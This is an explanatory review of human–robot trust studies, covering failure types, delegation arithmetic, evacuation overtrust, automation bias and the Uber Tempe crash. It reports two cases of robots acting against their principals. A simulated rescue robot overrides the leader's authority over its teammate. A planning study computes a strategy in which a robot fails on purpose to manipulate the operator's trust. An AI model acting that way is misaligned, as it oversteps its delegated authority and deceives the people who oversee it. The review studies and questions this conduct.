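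In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants operate a robot through difficult scenarios in which its autonomy became unreliable at different points. These drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched between levels of autonomy, and how well they thought they had performed. Participants behaved differently after an early drop than after a middle or late one, a difference that counting successes and failures without regard to order cannot explain. A questionnaire at the end of the run can miss the effect of an early drop altogether.

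Desai and colleagues also found that people's trust was more closely tied to their own actions than to the robot's performance. The Beta model does not include those actions. An operator who has just steered the robot into a wall may trust it less, even though the robot's record has not changed.

### What kind of failure it was

The model treats every failure alike. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do too. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, people bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet. The bet and the rating together gave a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot). The table gives the average change in that score after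 each failure, and after the same failure followed immediately by a success.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
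| Binned the bottle with no failure | n/a | +1.31 |

People seem to have minded a robot that handled objects clumsily more than one that picked the wrong object. A robot that puts a stapler in the bin has at least shown that it can pick something up and drop it in the right place. One participant said, "I know it is capable but not sure overall". The mildest error often went unnoticed, and 42 per cent of those who saw the thermos go into the bin thought the robot had done its job. The ranking is tentative because the difference between the five failures narrowly missed the threshold for strong evidence once Violette and colleagues had corrected for running several tests, and because an earlier experiment they cite found that slips and mistakes lowered trust equally.

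Freezing did much less harm in the experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, where 54 people took turns with a robot to assemble puzzles. People who saw all three types of failure rated a 15-second freeze as less severe than putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip it. This is probably because the robot placed its piece after the pause, while the one in the video gave up. That explanation fits the outcome bias in the memory test and the right-hand column of the table, where Violette and colleagues found no significant difference between a success after a failure and a success without one.

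Trust also recovered faster in the betting experiment than the illustration of the Beta model would suggest. After a failure and two successful videos, people were on average more confident in the robot than before they had seen it do anything, though less confident than people whose first video had included a success (3.88 against 4.58). If failures counted triple, two successes could make up for one failure only if trust had started at 0.40 or lower. One participant reasoned that "the error from the first attempt has been resolved". Someone who thinks a fault has gone away has reason to discount it, unlike someone who thinks it is built in. The Beta model cannot represent this difference because it records only that the robot failed.

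Some participants thought the robot that put a pen in a mug was disobeying its instructions. That would make the failure a moral one, more like a colleague refusing a task than doing it clumsily. It is not clear which kind of failure damages trust more. Ching Guo's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), cites a meta-analysis in which violations of ability damaged trust more than violations of benevolence or integrity. But the distrust caused by moral violations may spread further. A robot that loses its way in smoke may still be good at carrying equipment, whereas one that conceals a missed room gives a firefighter reason to doubt all its reports.

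### Repeated failures, and whether the robot notices

A robot that keeps failing in the same way is at least predictable. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe professional dancers who came to trust an erratic robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. To test whether consistency helps in general, the researchers had their robot fail in three of the six puzzles. It failed the same way each time for 18 people and in three different ways for the other 36.

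Trust did not differ significantly between people who saw the same failure repeated and people who saw varied failures, after the second failure or the third. Those who saw varied failures rated the robot as less intelligent after the second one, but the difference barely reached significance and had disappeared by the third. The paper's abstract nonetheless reports that repeating the same failure did less damage to both trust and perceived intelligence. A larger experiment might confirm this for trust.

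A failure lowered trust more when the previous failure had been mild. Tabatabaei and colleagues attribute this to expectations, since a person who has seen only a harmless pause still expects the robot to succeed. They recommend special care when a severe failure follows a mild one. Their data only partly support this recommendation, because the effect of the earlier failure did not depend significantly on how severe the new one was.

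A stronger result was that people trusted the robot significantly more if it acknowledged a problem after misplacing or failing to grip a piece. A vague acknowledgement, where the robot said something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it, did about as well as naming the fault, apologising and moving the piece if necessary. In puzzles where the robot carried on as if nothing had happened, several people didn't know whether to step in. Acknowledging a freeze made no significant difference, perhaps because there was nothing left to fix and some people had mistaken the freeze for normal processing time.

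People may stop relying on a robot sooner than these ratings suggest. In construction-style tasks, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that people became less willing to give the robot another task after as few as two errors. It recommends that robots automatically start asking for human confirmation after repeated errors.

### Whether people judge machines more harshly than humans

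Many researchers believe that people forgive a human error more readily than the same error by a machine. The best-known evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money depending on the choice. People who had seen the model make forecasts and err were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. A common explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so they judge any error harshly.

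Ching Guo (not the Guo of the Beta model) tested this with a robot working beside people. Forty participants built figures from blocks, following instructions from a human teammate for half of them and a humanoid robot called Navel for the rest. The first round went well. In the second, the teammate gave a wrong instruction and admitted it before participants rated their trust. The teammate then apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful, and the third round went well.

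| Average rating | After round 1 | After the mistake | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence: human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence: robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence: human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence: robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to depend: human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to depend: robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Averaged over the three measures, trust in the human fell by about 1.3 points after the mistake and trust in the robot by about 0.3. Guo suggests that trust in the human fell more because it started higher. That can explain only part of the gap, because in the Beta model a failure reduces trust in proportion to its level beforehand. Other things being equal, trust in the human should have fallen by perhaps a third more than trust in the robot, but it fell by about four times as much.

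Ratings of competence, which the mistake bore on most directly, started almost level for the human and the robot and fell by about the same amount. The robot's average across the separate measures held up because people thought it more benevolent after the mistake than before, possibly because it had just taken the blame. This suggests that people judged the human and the robot about equally harshly for the error itself.

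The thesis is weaker evidence than the forecasting experiments, which involved many more people and a choice with money at stake. Guo found many of the participants through friends, and some of those friends, along with Guo's sister, played the human teammate. Unlike the teammates in the thesis, the statistical model in the forecasting experiments neither admitted its errors nor apologised for them. One result in the thesis does resemble algorithm aversion. Right after the mistake, people were equally willing to depend on the human and the robot, but after the apology and a successful third round, their willingness rose by 1.35 points for the human and only 0.58 for the robot.

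## How trust affects the speed and safety of human–robot teams

A robot speeds up a team only if someone leaves part of the work to it and does something else meanwhile. Kox (2025), in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, gives the example of a soldier who counts objects in hostile territory while a robot watches for threats. If he keeps looking up to check for threats himself, he counts more slowly and the robot adds little, but if he never looks up, a gunman the robot misses may kill him. How he divides his attention depends partly on how much he trusts the robot.

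### When to hand over a task

The firefighter faces a similar choice each time she reaches a room. Let h be her chance of searching it properly, p the robot's chance, and C the cost of a failed search in minutes. If she searches the room herself, the average cost is the time she spends plus (1 − h)C. If she sends the robot, it is the time she spends directing it plus (1 − p)C. Sending the robot is therefore better when

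(h − p)C < minutes of her time saved.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that she succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the robot 97 per cent, a failure loses 1,000 minutes, and sending the robot saves her 15. The robot's extra failures lose 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 minutes on average, which is more than 15, so she should search the room herself. But she doesn't know p and has to estimate it, and her estimate depends on how much she trusts the robot. If she believes the robot succeeds 98 per cent of the time, she expects its extra failures to lose only 10 minutes, so she sends it.

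An error of one percentage point is enough to change her decision. Experience would rarely correct it, because in 100 searches a robot with a 97 per cent chance of success fails three times on average, and one with a 98 per cent chance fails twice. The error wastes only 5 minutes a room here, but if the robot really succeeded only 90 per cent of the time, using it would save 15 minutes a room and lose 90 to the extra failures. The time lost to undertrust, unlike that lost to overtrust, can never exceed those 15 minutes as long as the robot is no better at searching than she is.

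Her trust has to be more accurate when a failure would do more harm. If a failure counted as a loss of 100 minutes, she should send any robot that succeeds more than 84 per cent of the time, so a rough idea of its ability would be enough. If a failure counted as a loss of 10,000 minutes, the robot would have to succeed more than 98.85 per cent of the time. It is reasonable to measure the harm in minutes when a failure means searching the room again. When a failure means leaving someone to die, the team first has to decide how much delay it would accept to avoid a given risk of death, which it cannot learn by measuring the robot.

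Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* that reliance depends on more than trust. Under this rule, it also depends on how rushed she is and how well she thinks she can search the room herself.

### How many robots one person can run

With several robots, the firefighter also has to decide how long to leave each one alone. Robotics researchers use the term neglect time for how long a robot keeps working usefully without attention, and interaction time for how long a person needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can run, called the fan-out, is

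neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention. The operator can attend to four other robots in those 60 seconds, so she can run five in total. If she distrusts the robots and returns to each after 30 seconds, she can run only three. The work done falls by half, a larger drop than in the number of robots, because she is always attending to one robot, which leaves two working at any moment instead of four.

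An operator who trusts her robots too much may take on more of them without getting more work done. Suppose she thinks each robot can manage alone for 120 seconds and takes on nine. Each still stops being useful after 60 seconds, then waits another minute for her. On average only four are working, the same as before, and any that wander off instead of waiting may do damage. The formula also assumes that the robots are identical, that she loses no time switching between them, and that she has no other work. A firefighter who is also searching rooms herself could run fewer.

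### What happens to checking

The firefighter could also send the robot and then check its work, rather than search the room herself or simply accept the robot's report. Suppose, in the first example, that a check takes 5 minutes and catches four out of five failures. For simplicity, suppose also that directing the robot takes none of her time.

| Who searches the room | Her time (minutes) | Average cost of failures (minutes) | Total |
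|---|---|---|---|
| The firefighter | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| The robot, unchecked | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| The robot, checked | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Repeating the search whenever a check finds a failure would add less than a minute on average. Checking therefore makes it worth using a robot that she should not use unchecked, and the room is more likely to be searched properly than if she searched it alone.

She will skip the check if she believes the robot succeeds more than about 99.4 per cent of the time, because the check would then not seem worth the time it takes. Her team would immediately save 5 minutes a room, while the extra failures would turn up in only two or three rooms in every hundred. A commander who looked at a week of completion times would probably see an improvement. The team would be gaining efficiency at the expense of safety, since the time savings are visible every day but come with rare,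 expensive failures that the checks would have caught.

Checking also limits fan-out, the number of robots one operator can run. If the operator spends an extra 15 seconds checking each robot's work whenever she attends to it, she can run three robots instead of five. Kox writes that needless monitoring slows a team down and adds to its workload, while blind trust is unsafe and can make people complacent. A team can sometimes avoid both problems by making checks quicker, for instance with a robot that sends back a photograph of each corner it has searched.

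### A search with two robots

These calculations treat people as if they weighed costs and probabilities. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* reports what 22 people did when they were searching with two robots that stopped responding. Milivojevic and colleagues ran the experiment in December 2023 in a former department store in Bristol. They recruited 20 members of the public on the spot, along with a police officer and a firefighter. Each participant played a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks after a fire, in a space of about 200 square metres.

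Each participant carried a tablet and looked for ten tags that stood for gas valves. Five were safe and earned one point each. The other five were damaged and earned five points, but only if the participant called one of two small wheeled robots, red or blue, and waited while it scanned a second tag near the floor. Two experimenters secretly drove the robots, and no participant suspected it. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding for three minutes, starting three minutes into the search. Anyone who called a robot during that time received only a message that it was unavailable.

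| Average per participant | No outage | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Trust afterwards (0 to 100) | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Messages sent to the robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Tags scanned alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Tags scanned with a robot | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |

People who experienced the outage trusted the robots less afterwards than people who didn't. Their trust fell from 73.3 to 60.5, but the drop was not statistically significant in a group of only 11. They also took over two minutes longer than the other group, but this delay can't be attributed to lost trust because nobody could complete a shared task during the three-minute outage. They completed almost as many shared tasks as the other group, and the difference was not significant. Most people went back to the damaged valves once the robots were responding again, whatever they now thought of the robots.

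Participants chose between the robots based more on distance than on trust. The two robots were practically identical, but participants completed more shared tasks with the blue one. Most participants set off anticlockwise because the researchers had demonstrated the task on that side, and the blue robot had set off in the same direction. In interviews, 14 of the 22 said they had called whichever robot was closer. That makes sense under the delegation rule, since a nearby robot saves waiting time. But distance also seems to have influenced what participants thought of the robots. One found the blue robot more dependable because "it was following me", and another was sure that the red one was twice as fast.

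Participants disagreed about what the silence meant. Some thought the robots were rude or selfish, and others assumed they were doing something more important. One person first suspected a signal fault, but after three or four refusals wondered "whether there was an integrity issue". Another said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Many people first tried the other robot, while some stood pressing the button and others carried on with the valves they could check alone. Carrying on wastes the least time of the three if the fault affects both robots, but people have no reason to choose it if they are told only that a robot is unavailable.

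### Moving in step

Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, used the same experiment to look for a sign of trust that a robot could detect during a mission. Ultrasound beacons on the robots and on each participant's hard hat recorded their movements. Whenever a robot was within two metres of the participant, the researchers compared the patterns of their speeds using cross-approximate entropy, which is lower when the two move in step.

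In the outage group, people who fell further out of step with the blue robot after the outage also tended to report a greater loss of trust (a correlation of −0.65 between the rise in entropy and the change in trust). The correlation for the red robot was −0.42, which was not significant in a group of ten, and in the group without an outage neither correlation was significant. This evidence is thin, because with four correlations tested, the chance that at least one will pass the usual threshold by luck is nearly one in five.

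Even if the link between trust and movement is real, trust may not be what changes the movement. Webb and colleagues point out that people may have struggled to get back into a rhythm with the robot after three minutes of working apart. *In Sync* (2023), a controlled experiment, supports the opposite effect, that movement changes trust. People gave a non-humanoid robot higher trust ratings when it moved in time with them than when it moved randomly or swayed from side to side. A designer could use this to make people comfortable around a robot, but it would raise their trust without making the robot better at its job.

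### When robots act without approval

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a simulated rescue in which a robot made a decision that belonged to the human. Thirty people each led a team of two software robots through a small flooded town on a screen, searching 14 buildings for injured people. RescueBot explored by itself and asked the leader what to do about obstacles and casualties, while HelperBot followed the leader and took orders. Some jobs, such as carrying a critically injured person, needed two team members.

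About four minutes in, RescueBot stopped asking and ordered HelperBot to help it. RescueBot then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also returned to a more advisory role, and they got a button to forbid it from calling on HelperBot. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

| | Before the incident | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 66.3 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
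| Promise, less autonomy and a button | 63.8 | 61.7 | 55.1 |

Trust fell during the mission, and the two groups did not differ significantly. RescueBot overrode the leader in both groups, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to its conduct. The simulation also slowed from about ten steps a second to less than one by the end, and several people complained that the robots were sluggish.

Some participants felt betrayed, while others liked a robot that took the initiative and left them with less to manage. One said the robots had acted entirely on his decisions, so he had either missed the incident or not minded it. Another didn't need full control as long as the robots kept him informed, but objected that RescueBot had taken HelperBot just when he needed it. This objection is as much practical as moral, because RescueBot had information about its own task but not about what the leader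 was about to do, so a decision that made sense for that task could still be bad for the team.

Asking permission could also delay the work. Participants had to follow both robots through a single chat window, and some missed questions or pressed the wrong button, which left a robot idle until they answered. Each request for approval cuts the robot's neglect time, which lowers fan-out. A robot that asks about everything will not overstep, but it may be barely useful. It would be better for the robot to ask when its choice affects someone else's work, as taking HelperBot did, and to clear a fallen tree without asking.

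### Keeping trust sufficient

The button in Kroon's experiment is a simple form of variable autonomy, since it let people change how much the robot could decide during the mission. Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it, and eight of those nine later lifted the ban at least once. Webb and Hunt base a scheme for managing trust on such changes. They call it trust satisficing, where "satisficing" means settling for something good enough, because the aim is enough trust for the task and no more than the robot deserves.

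The team can do this by raising trust that is too low or lowering trust that is too high, for example with a warning that the next task may be beyond the robot. It can also give a person more control, which reduces the trust the task requires and can work even if nobody's opinion of the robot changes. Suppose the firefighter in the first example steers the robot through a difficult doorway and then lets it search alone. If that raises its chance of success from 97 to 98.5 per cent and cuts the time she saves from 15 minutes to 10, the extra failures now lose 5 minutes on average, which is less than the time saved, so sending the robot becomes the better choice.

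Webb and Hunt want teams to agree on the rules for such changes before a mission. A slow robot mapping an empty building might have full autonomy. An unreliable drone near civilians would have to hand back control, or a person would have to take it. If a robot watching a building finds a civilian who needs help getting out, a human should decide whether it helps or keeps watching. The rules would also state when a robot must report uncertainty and who is responsible for its actions.

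During the mission, each robot would continually estimate how far it should trust its teammates and how far they trust it. It would infer their trust from signs such as fewer delegated tasks, more overrides, closer monitoring or people keeping their distance. Afterwards, the team would use the logs to work out whether a different response would have gone better.

Nobody has yet tested the whole proposed system. The agreed rules are its most convincing part, because they would help even if its estimates of trust were poor. They may well be, since trust is hard to infer from behaviour. A robot that mistook an override for distrust and tried to regain the operator's trust would interrupt her needlessly. Taking control also uses the operator's time, and someone who has been busy with four other robots may not know enough about the fifth one's surroundings to steer it safely. Crews who meet an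 unfamiliar robot at an emergency would have little time to agree rules, so Webb and Hunt suggest that fire services and armed forces adopt standard ones.

### Robots that plan around the operator's trust

Webb and Hunt's robots would respond to changes in trust. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that takes the operator's trust into account before choosing what to do. The task was to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a tabletop. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or move the object herself. The human–robot team scored points depending on the outcome. The bottom row of the data table follows from these scores by the same reasoning as the delegation rule.

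| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the robot alone if its chance of success is above | 0% | 67% | 75% |

The robot cannot observe trust directly, so it keeps a probability for each of seven levels of trust and updates these as the work goes on. The researchers used data from 222 online participants to estimate how each outcome changes trust and how trust affects the chance that a person will step in. In their model, a person's trust determines b, her belief that the robot will succeed with a given object. Her expected score if she doesn't step in is v = b × (score for success) + (1 − b) × (score for failure), and the probability that she doesn't step in is 1/(1 + e^−v). For the wine glass, this probability is about 5 per cent if she thinks the robot has a 50 per cent chance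 of success, and 86 per cent if she thinks it has a 90 per cent chance. For a bottle, it is above 60 per cent even if she thinks the robot has only a 50 per cent chance.

The robot then chooses the sequence of actions with the highest expected total score. It cleared the bottles first, which hardly anyone minded, and left the wine glass until last. A second robot that ignored trust went for the glass first, because it was worth the most. In an online experiment with 201 new participants, people stepped in 31 per cent less often for the glass and 54 per cent less often for the can when the robot planned around their trust. With a real robot arm and 20 participants, the reductions were 71 per cent for the glass and 100 per cent for the can. Teams whose robot planned around trust scored significantly higher in both experiments.

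Both robots always succeeded in these tests, so every intervention was a mistake, and anything that discouraged people from intervening would improve the score. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups as the task went on. The planning robot scored better largely because it left the risky object until people had seen it succeed with the safe ones.

Chen and colleagues then considered a robot that would break the glass nine times out of ten. The best plan they computed was to reach for the can first, to see whether the person stepped in. If she didn't, the robot would deliberately drop the bottles so that she would trust it too little to let it try the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan that tried to make trust as high as possible. The difference is small and the people were all simulated, but in this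 case maximising trust made the result worse.

The robot arm would not have needed to drop anything on purpose to show that it couldn't handle a glass if it had been able to speak, or if the rules of the task had let it leave the glass to the person. A person who discovered that a robot had been failing on purpose would also have good reason to doubt its integrity. The model leaves this out because it assumes that trust depends only on how well the robot performs. Later planners work on similar principles. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), a robot estimates how much it is trusted by a supervisor who may take over from it, and revises the estimate after each incident according to how well it handled the incident.

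### Whether more trust improves results

More trust helps a team only if it changes someone's behaviour for the better. In the first example, the firefighter makes the same decision whether she puts the robot's chance of success at 98 per cent or 99.9. In the table-clearing experiment, more trust helped because people had been stepping in to stop a robot that never failed. In the hospital delivery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, however, low trust was better for the score. Whether more trust improves results depends on whether people began with too little or too much, so no general relation between the two should be expected.

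Kalluri's simulation of March 2026 appears to show no link between the two. It modelled five people working with five robots for about 33 hours, with 50 runs of each scenario. The table gives three of the five scenarios. Productivity is the number of tasks completed per 1,000 minutes that a person or robot spent in the simulation.

| | Baseline | Reliable robots, wary people | Unreliable robots, trusting people |
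|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reliability | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Trust at the start | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Average trust in the results | 58.6 | 38.2 | 73.2 |
| Tasks that succeeded | 50.8% | 63.8% | 33.4% |
| Productivity | 3.28 | 4.29 | 2.15 |

In Kalluri's simulation, most of the differences in output came from how reliable the robots were. The least trusting team got the most done and the most trusting team the least, but much of that contrast was there from the start, because Kalluri had paired the more reliable robots with wary people and the less reliable ones with trusting people. Low trust could also hardly have slowed the least trusting team, because the simulated teams were busy at least 99 per cent of the time in every scenario.

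A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions and suggest combinations of people and robots worth testing, but it can't show that people behave as its rules assume. Kalluri compared eight of the model's effects on trust with the pooled results of human experiments, and four fell within the expected range. The most alarming result, that simulated people kept trusting robots that failed two times out of three, conflicts with the memory test by Yang and colleagues, in which people trusted an aid less the more often it was wrong.

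Kalluri's explanation for the wary team's success is more promising. The robots in that scenario also communicated more and were more transparent, so people could check what they were doing instead of relying on trust. If this is right, a team could be both fast and safe without anybody trusting the robots very much. But the same scenario also had the most reliable robots, which may explain the team's success instead. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give people equally reliable robots that differed only in how easy they were to check.

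## Why people trust robots too much

In the memory test by Yang and colleagues, people trusted an aid less each time it gave bad advice. People in an emergency may be more forgiving. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), all the people who had watched a robot get lost still followed it a few minutes later during a staged fire.

### The evacuation experiment

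According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the researchers did not tell the volunteers, most of them students, what the experiment was about. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side led each volunteer to a conference room, where the volunteer closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. It took an efficient route for 13 of the 26 people in the main experiment. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

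Meanwhile the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the door they had come in by, which had exit signs.

This is striking because people usually leave a building by the door they came in through, as Wagner notes in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. But following the robot was not obviously dangerous. It was pointing to a real exit, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a conference room may still direct people to the exits correctly. The group was also small. Even if a fifth of people would refuse to follow a robot they had seen get lost, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that a group of 13 included none of them.

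The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. In some trials the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter apologised that it was "broken again". In others it pointed, during the fire, to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left through the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment had followed it, so 11 of the 16 people in the later trials must have done so too. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the fire, and even when it pointed to the dark room, most did not go back the way they had come. The dark-room trials are the experiment's best evidence of overtrust, but they included only six people.

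### Why people followed the robot

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure and that people were more likely to trust it under time pressure. They had reason to think the emergency mattered, because people in their earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes experiments of this kind, in which a robot could guide people through a virtual maze.

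However, the staged fire differed from the simulations in more than the smoke, since it also had a real robot, a real building and researchers close by. Wagner reports that participants gave the fire low scores for realism, so many may not have been very frightened. Fear may also matter less in real fires than one might expect, since *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites research showing that people rarely panic in emergencies and tend to form calm crowds and follow them.

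People who doubted the fire had a good reason to follow the robot, because a university would not let its own robot lead them into danger. According to a 2018 column in Communications of the ACM by Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, most participants said afterwards that they thought the robot knew more than they did, or that nobody would or could have programmed it to lead people astray. The second reason is about trust in the people behind the robot. The experiment cannot separate this from trust in the robot, because the same people provided the robot and ran the experiment. A comparison group guided by an illuminated arrow, or by a stranger in a high-visibility vest, would have helped to separate the two.

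Many participants also had little other information about how to get out. Wagner reports that few of them noticed the exit sign, because they were concentrating on the robot. That could explain why all 26 followed the robot in the main experiment, but not why people stayed with a robot that was pointing into a dark room, since they knew at least one other way out.

### Robots against crowds

Wagner's group later found that people are less likely to follow a robot when other people are going a different way. In a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), participants could follow either a robot or groups of people running towards another exit, and most followed the crowd. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues found in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2020) that people were more likely to follow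 a robot against a simulated crowd if it explained itself.

These results suggest that a guide robot doesn't have much authority of its own, because a few animated strangers were enough to override it. But both experiments took place on a screen, and the group had already found that people trusted robots less on a screen than in the staged fire. By 2023 the group had tested nearly 70 people in new trials with physical robots and planned to add actors who ignore the robot's directions. *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (Wagner, 2024) still concludes that people tend to overtrust robots.

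People may also obey a robot they don't trust. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and others in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests. Participants thought the erratic robot was less reliable, but were just as willing to do what it asked.

### Letting a robot into a locked building

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would let a robot through a locked door if it asked. A hidden operator controlled a small wheeled robot at the entrances of two Harvard dormitories. The robot asked passers-by to let it in or, in some trials, out. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier students had received an email about thieves who had entered that way. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of Robot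 Grub, a fictional delivery company.

| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups who helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot, asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Robot with cookies, asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The cookies made a large difference to people who were alone. Many who met the robot without cookies said they couldn't tell what it was for, while almost everyone who met the robot with cookies thought it was delivering them. The box gave the robot an apparent purpose, but it was no evidence of who had sent the robot or what else it might be carrying.

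In 15 of the 72 encounters, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped it anyway. People helped in only 29 of the other 57 encounters. The difference was not statistically significant, and it doesn't show that suspicion made people more helpful. Many people may have mentioned a bomb only because an interviewer asked afterwards what concerned them. People in 18 encounters declined the interview, so anyone who was suspicious and walked away may not have been counted among the suspicious. Booth and colleagues say the participants did not seem to be joking. They suggest diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, in which each person assumes that somebody else, such as the dormitory's security guard, will deal with the danger.

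Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which is too broad. One woman admitted she let the robot in only to post a video of it, and others may have held the door out of politeness. Trust played some part, since people who said they trusted autonomous systems more were more likely to help (a correlation of 0.38). But people also let human strangers through doors. Booth and colleagues cite a US government test from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, a higher success rate than the robot had even with cookies.

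### Assuming knowledge the robot lacks

The *Communications of the ACM* column defines overtrust as a misunderstanding of risk. A person who overtrusts a robot underestimates how likely it is to make a mistake, how much harm the mistake would do, or both. People can underestimate the likelihood because they assume the robot has information it lacks. Someone in the staged fire might have assumed that the guide robot was connected to the building's alarms and could tell where the fire was. Watching it get lost earlier would not have corrected that belief, because finding a conference room and locating a fire are different abilities.

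The column adds that people tend to assume a robot is doing what its developers intended, when it may be malfunctioning. The robot that drove in circles could have been following a plan that its passenger didn't understand. This kind of overtrust is hard for people to detect in themselves because they don't realise they are ignoring evidence.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when other information contradicts it. It differs from assuming that the machine knows more than it does, because the person already has the contrary information. A volunteer who followed the robot may have shown automation bias, but only if they had noticed the exit sign.

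The bias extends beyond robots. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a 2024 review, reports that people trust automation too much and too quickly, and more than they trust other people. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a 2026 paper, cites recent experiments in which people often followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted their own judgement. In the paper's own study, users said whether their trust matched the system's performance, but that performance was not measured. Their answers can't reveal overtrust, because people who trust a system too much will usually think they trust it the right amount.

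People are sometimes right to defer to a machine. If a robot's thermal camera shows a person in a room that looks empty to a firefighter, she should believe the camera. Deference is a bias only when the machine is less likely to be right than the information it contradicts.

### Attention that fades

Complacency means not monitoring a machine closely enough, usually because it rarely fails. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish it from overtrust, in which a person believes the machine can do more than it can. A complacent operator might recognize that the machine could fail at any moment but still not watch it closely.

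Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied how people come to check on a robot less often. They asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day people chose between a day trip with no means of calling home and a boring drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row. The cat died if its owner chose the day trip on all three days. Trust rose rapidly during the successful weeks, and people checked less often. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect.

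It was reasonable to check less as the successes mounted, but three weeks is a short record. If an owner initially considered every success rate equally likely, then after 21 successes the chance of seven more in a row would be 22/29, which leaves a 24 per cent chance of at least one failure in the final week. Few people would accept that risk to a real cat, but the participants' cats were imaginary.

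People are more likely to trust a machine too much when it is reliable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed the research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found evidence of complacency in settings from air traffic control to simulated factories, and noted that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Making a machine more reliable can therefore make the person watching it less likely to notice a failure, which offsets part of the improvement.

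### The Uber crash in Tempe

The NTSB wrote that report about the death of a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car from Uber's self-driving division hit her at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake in an emergency if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over.

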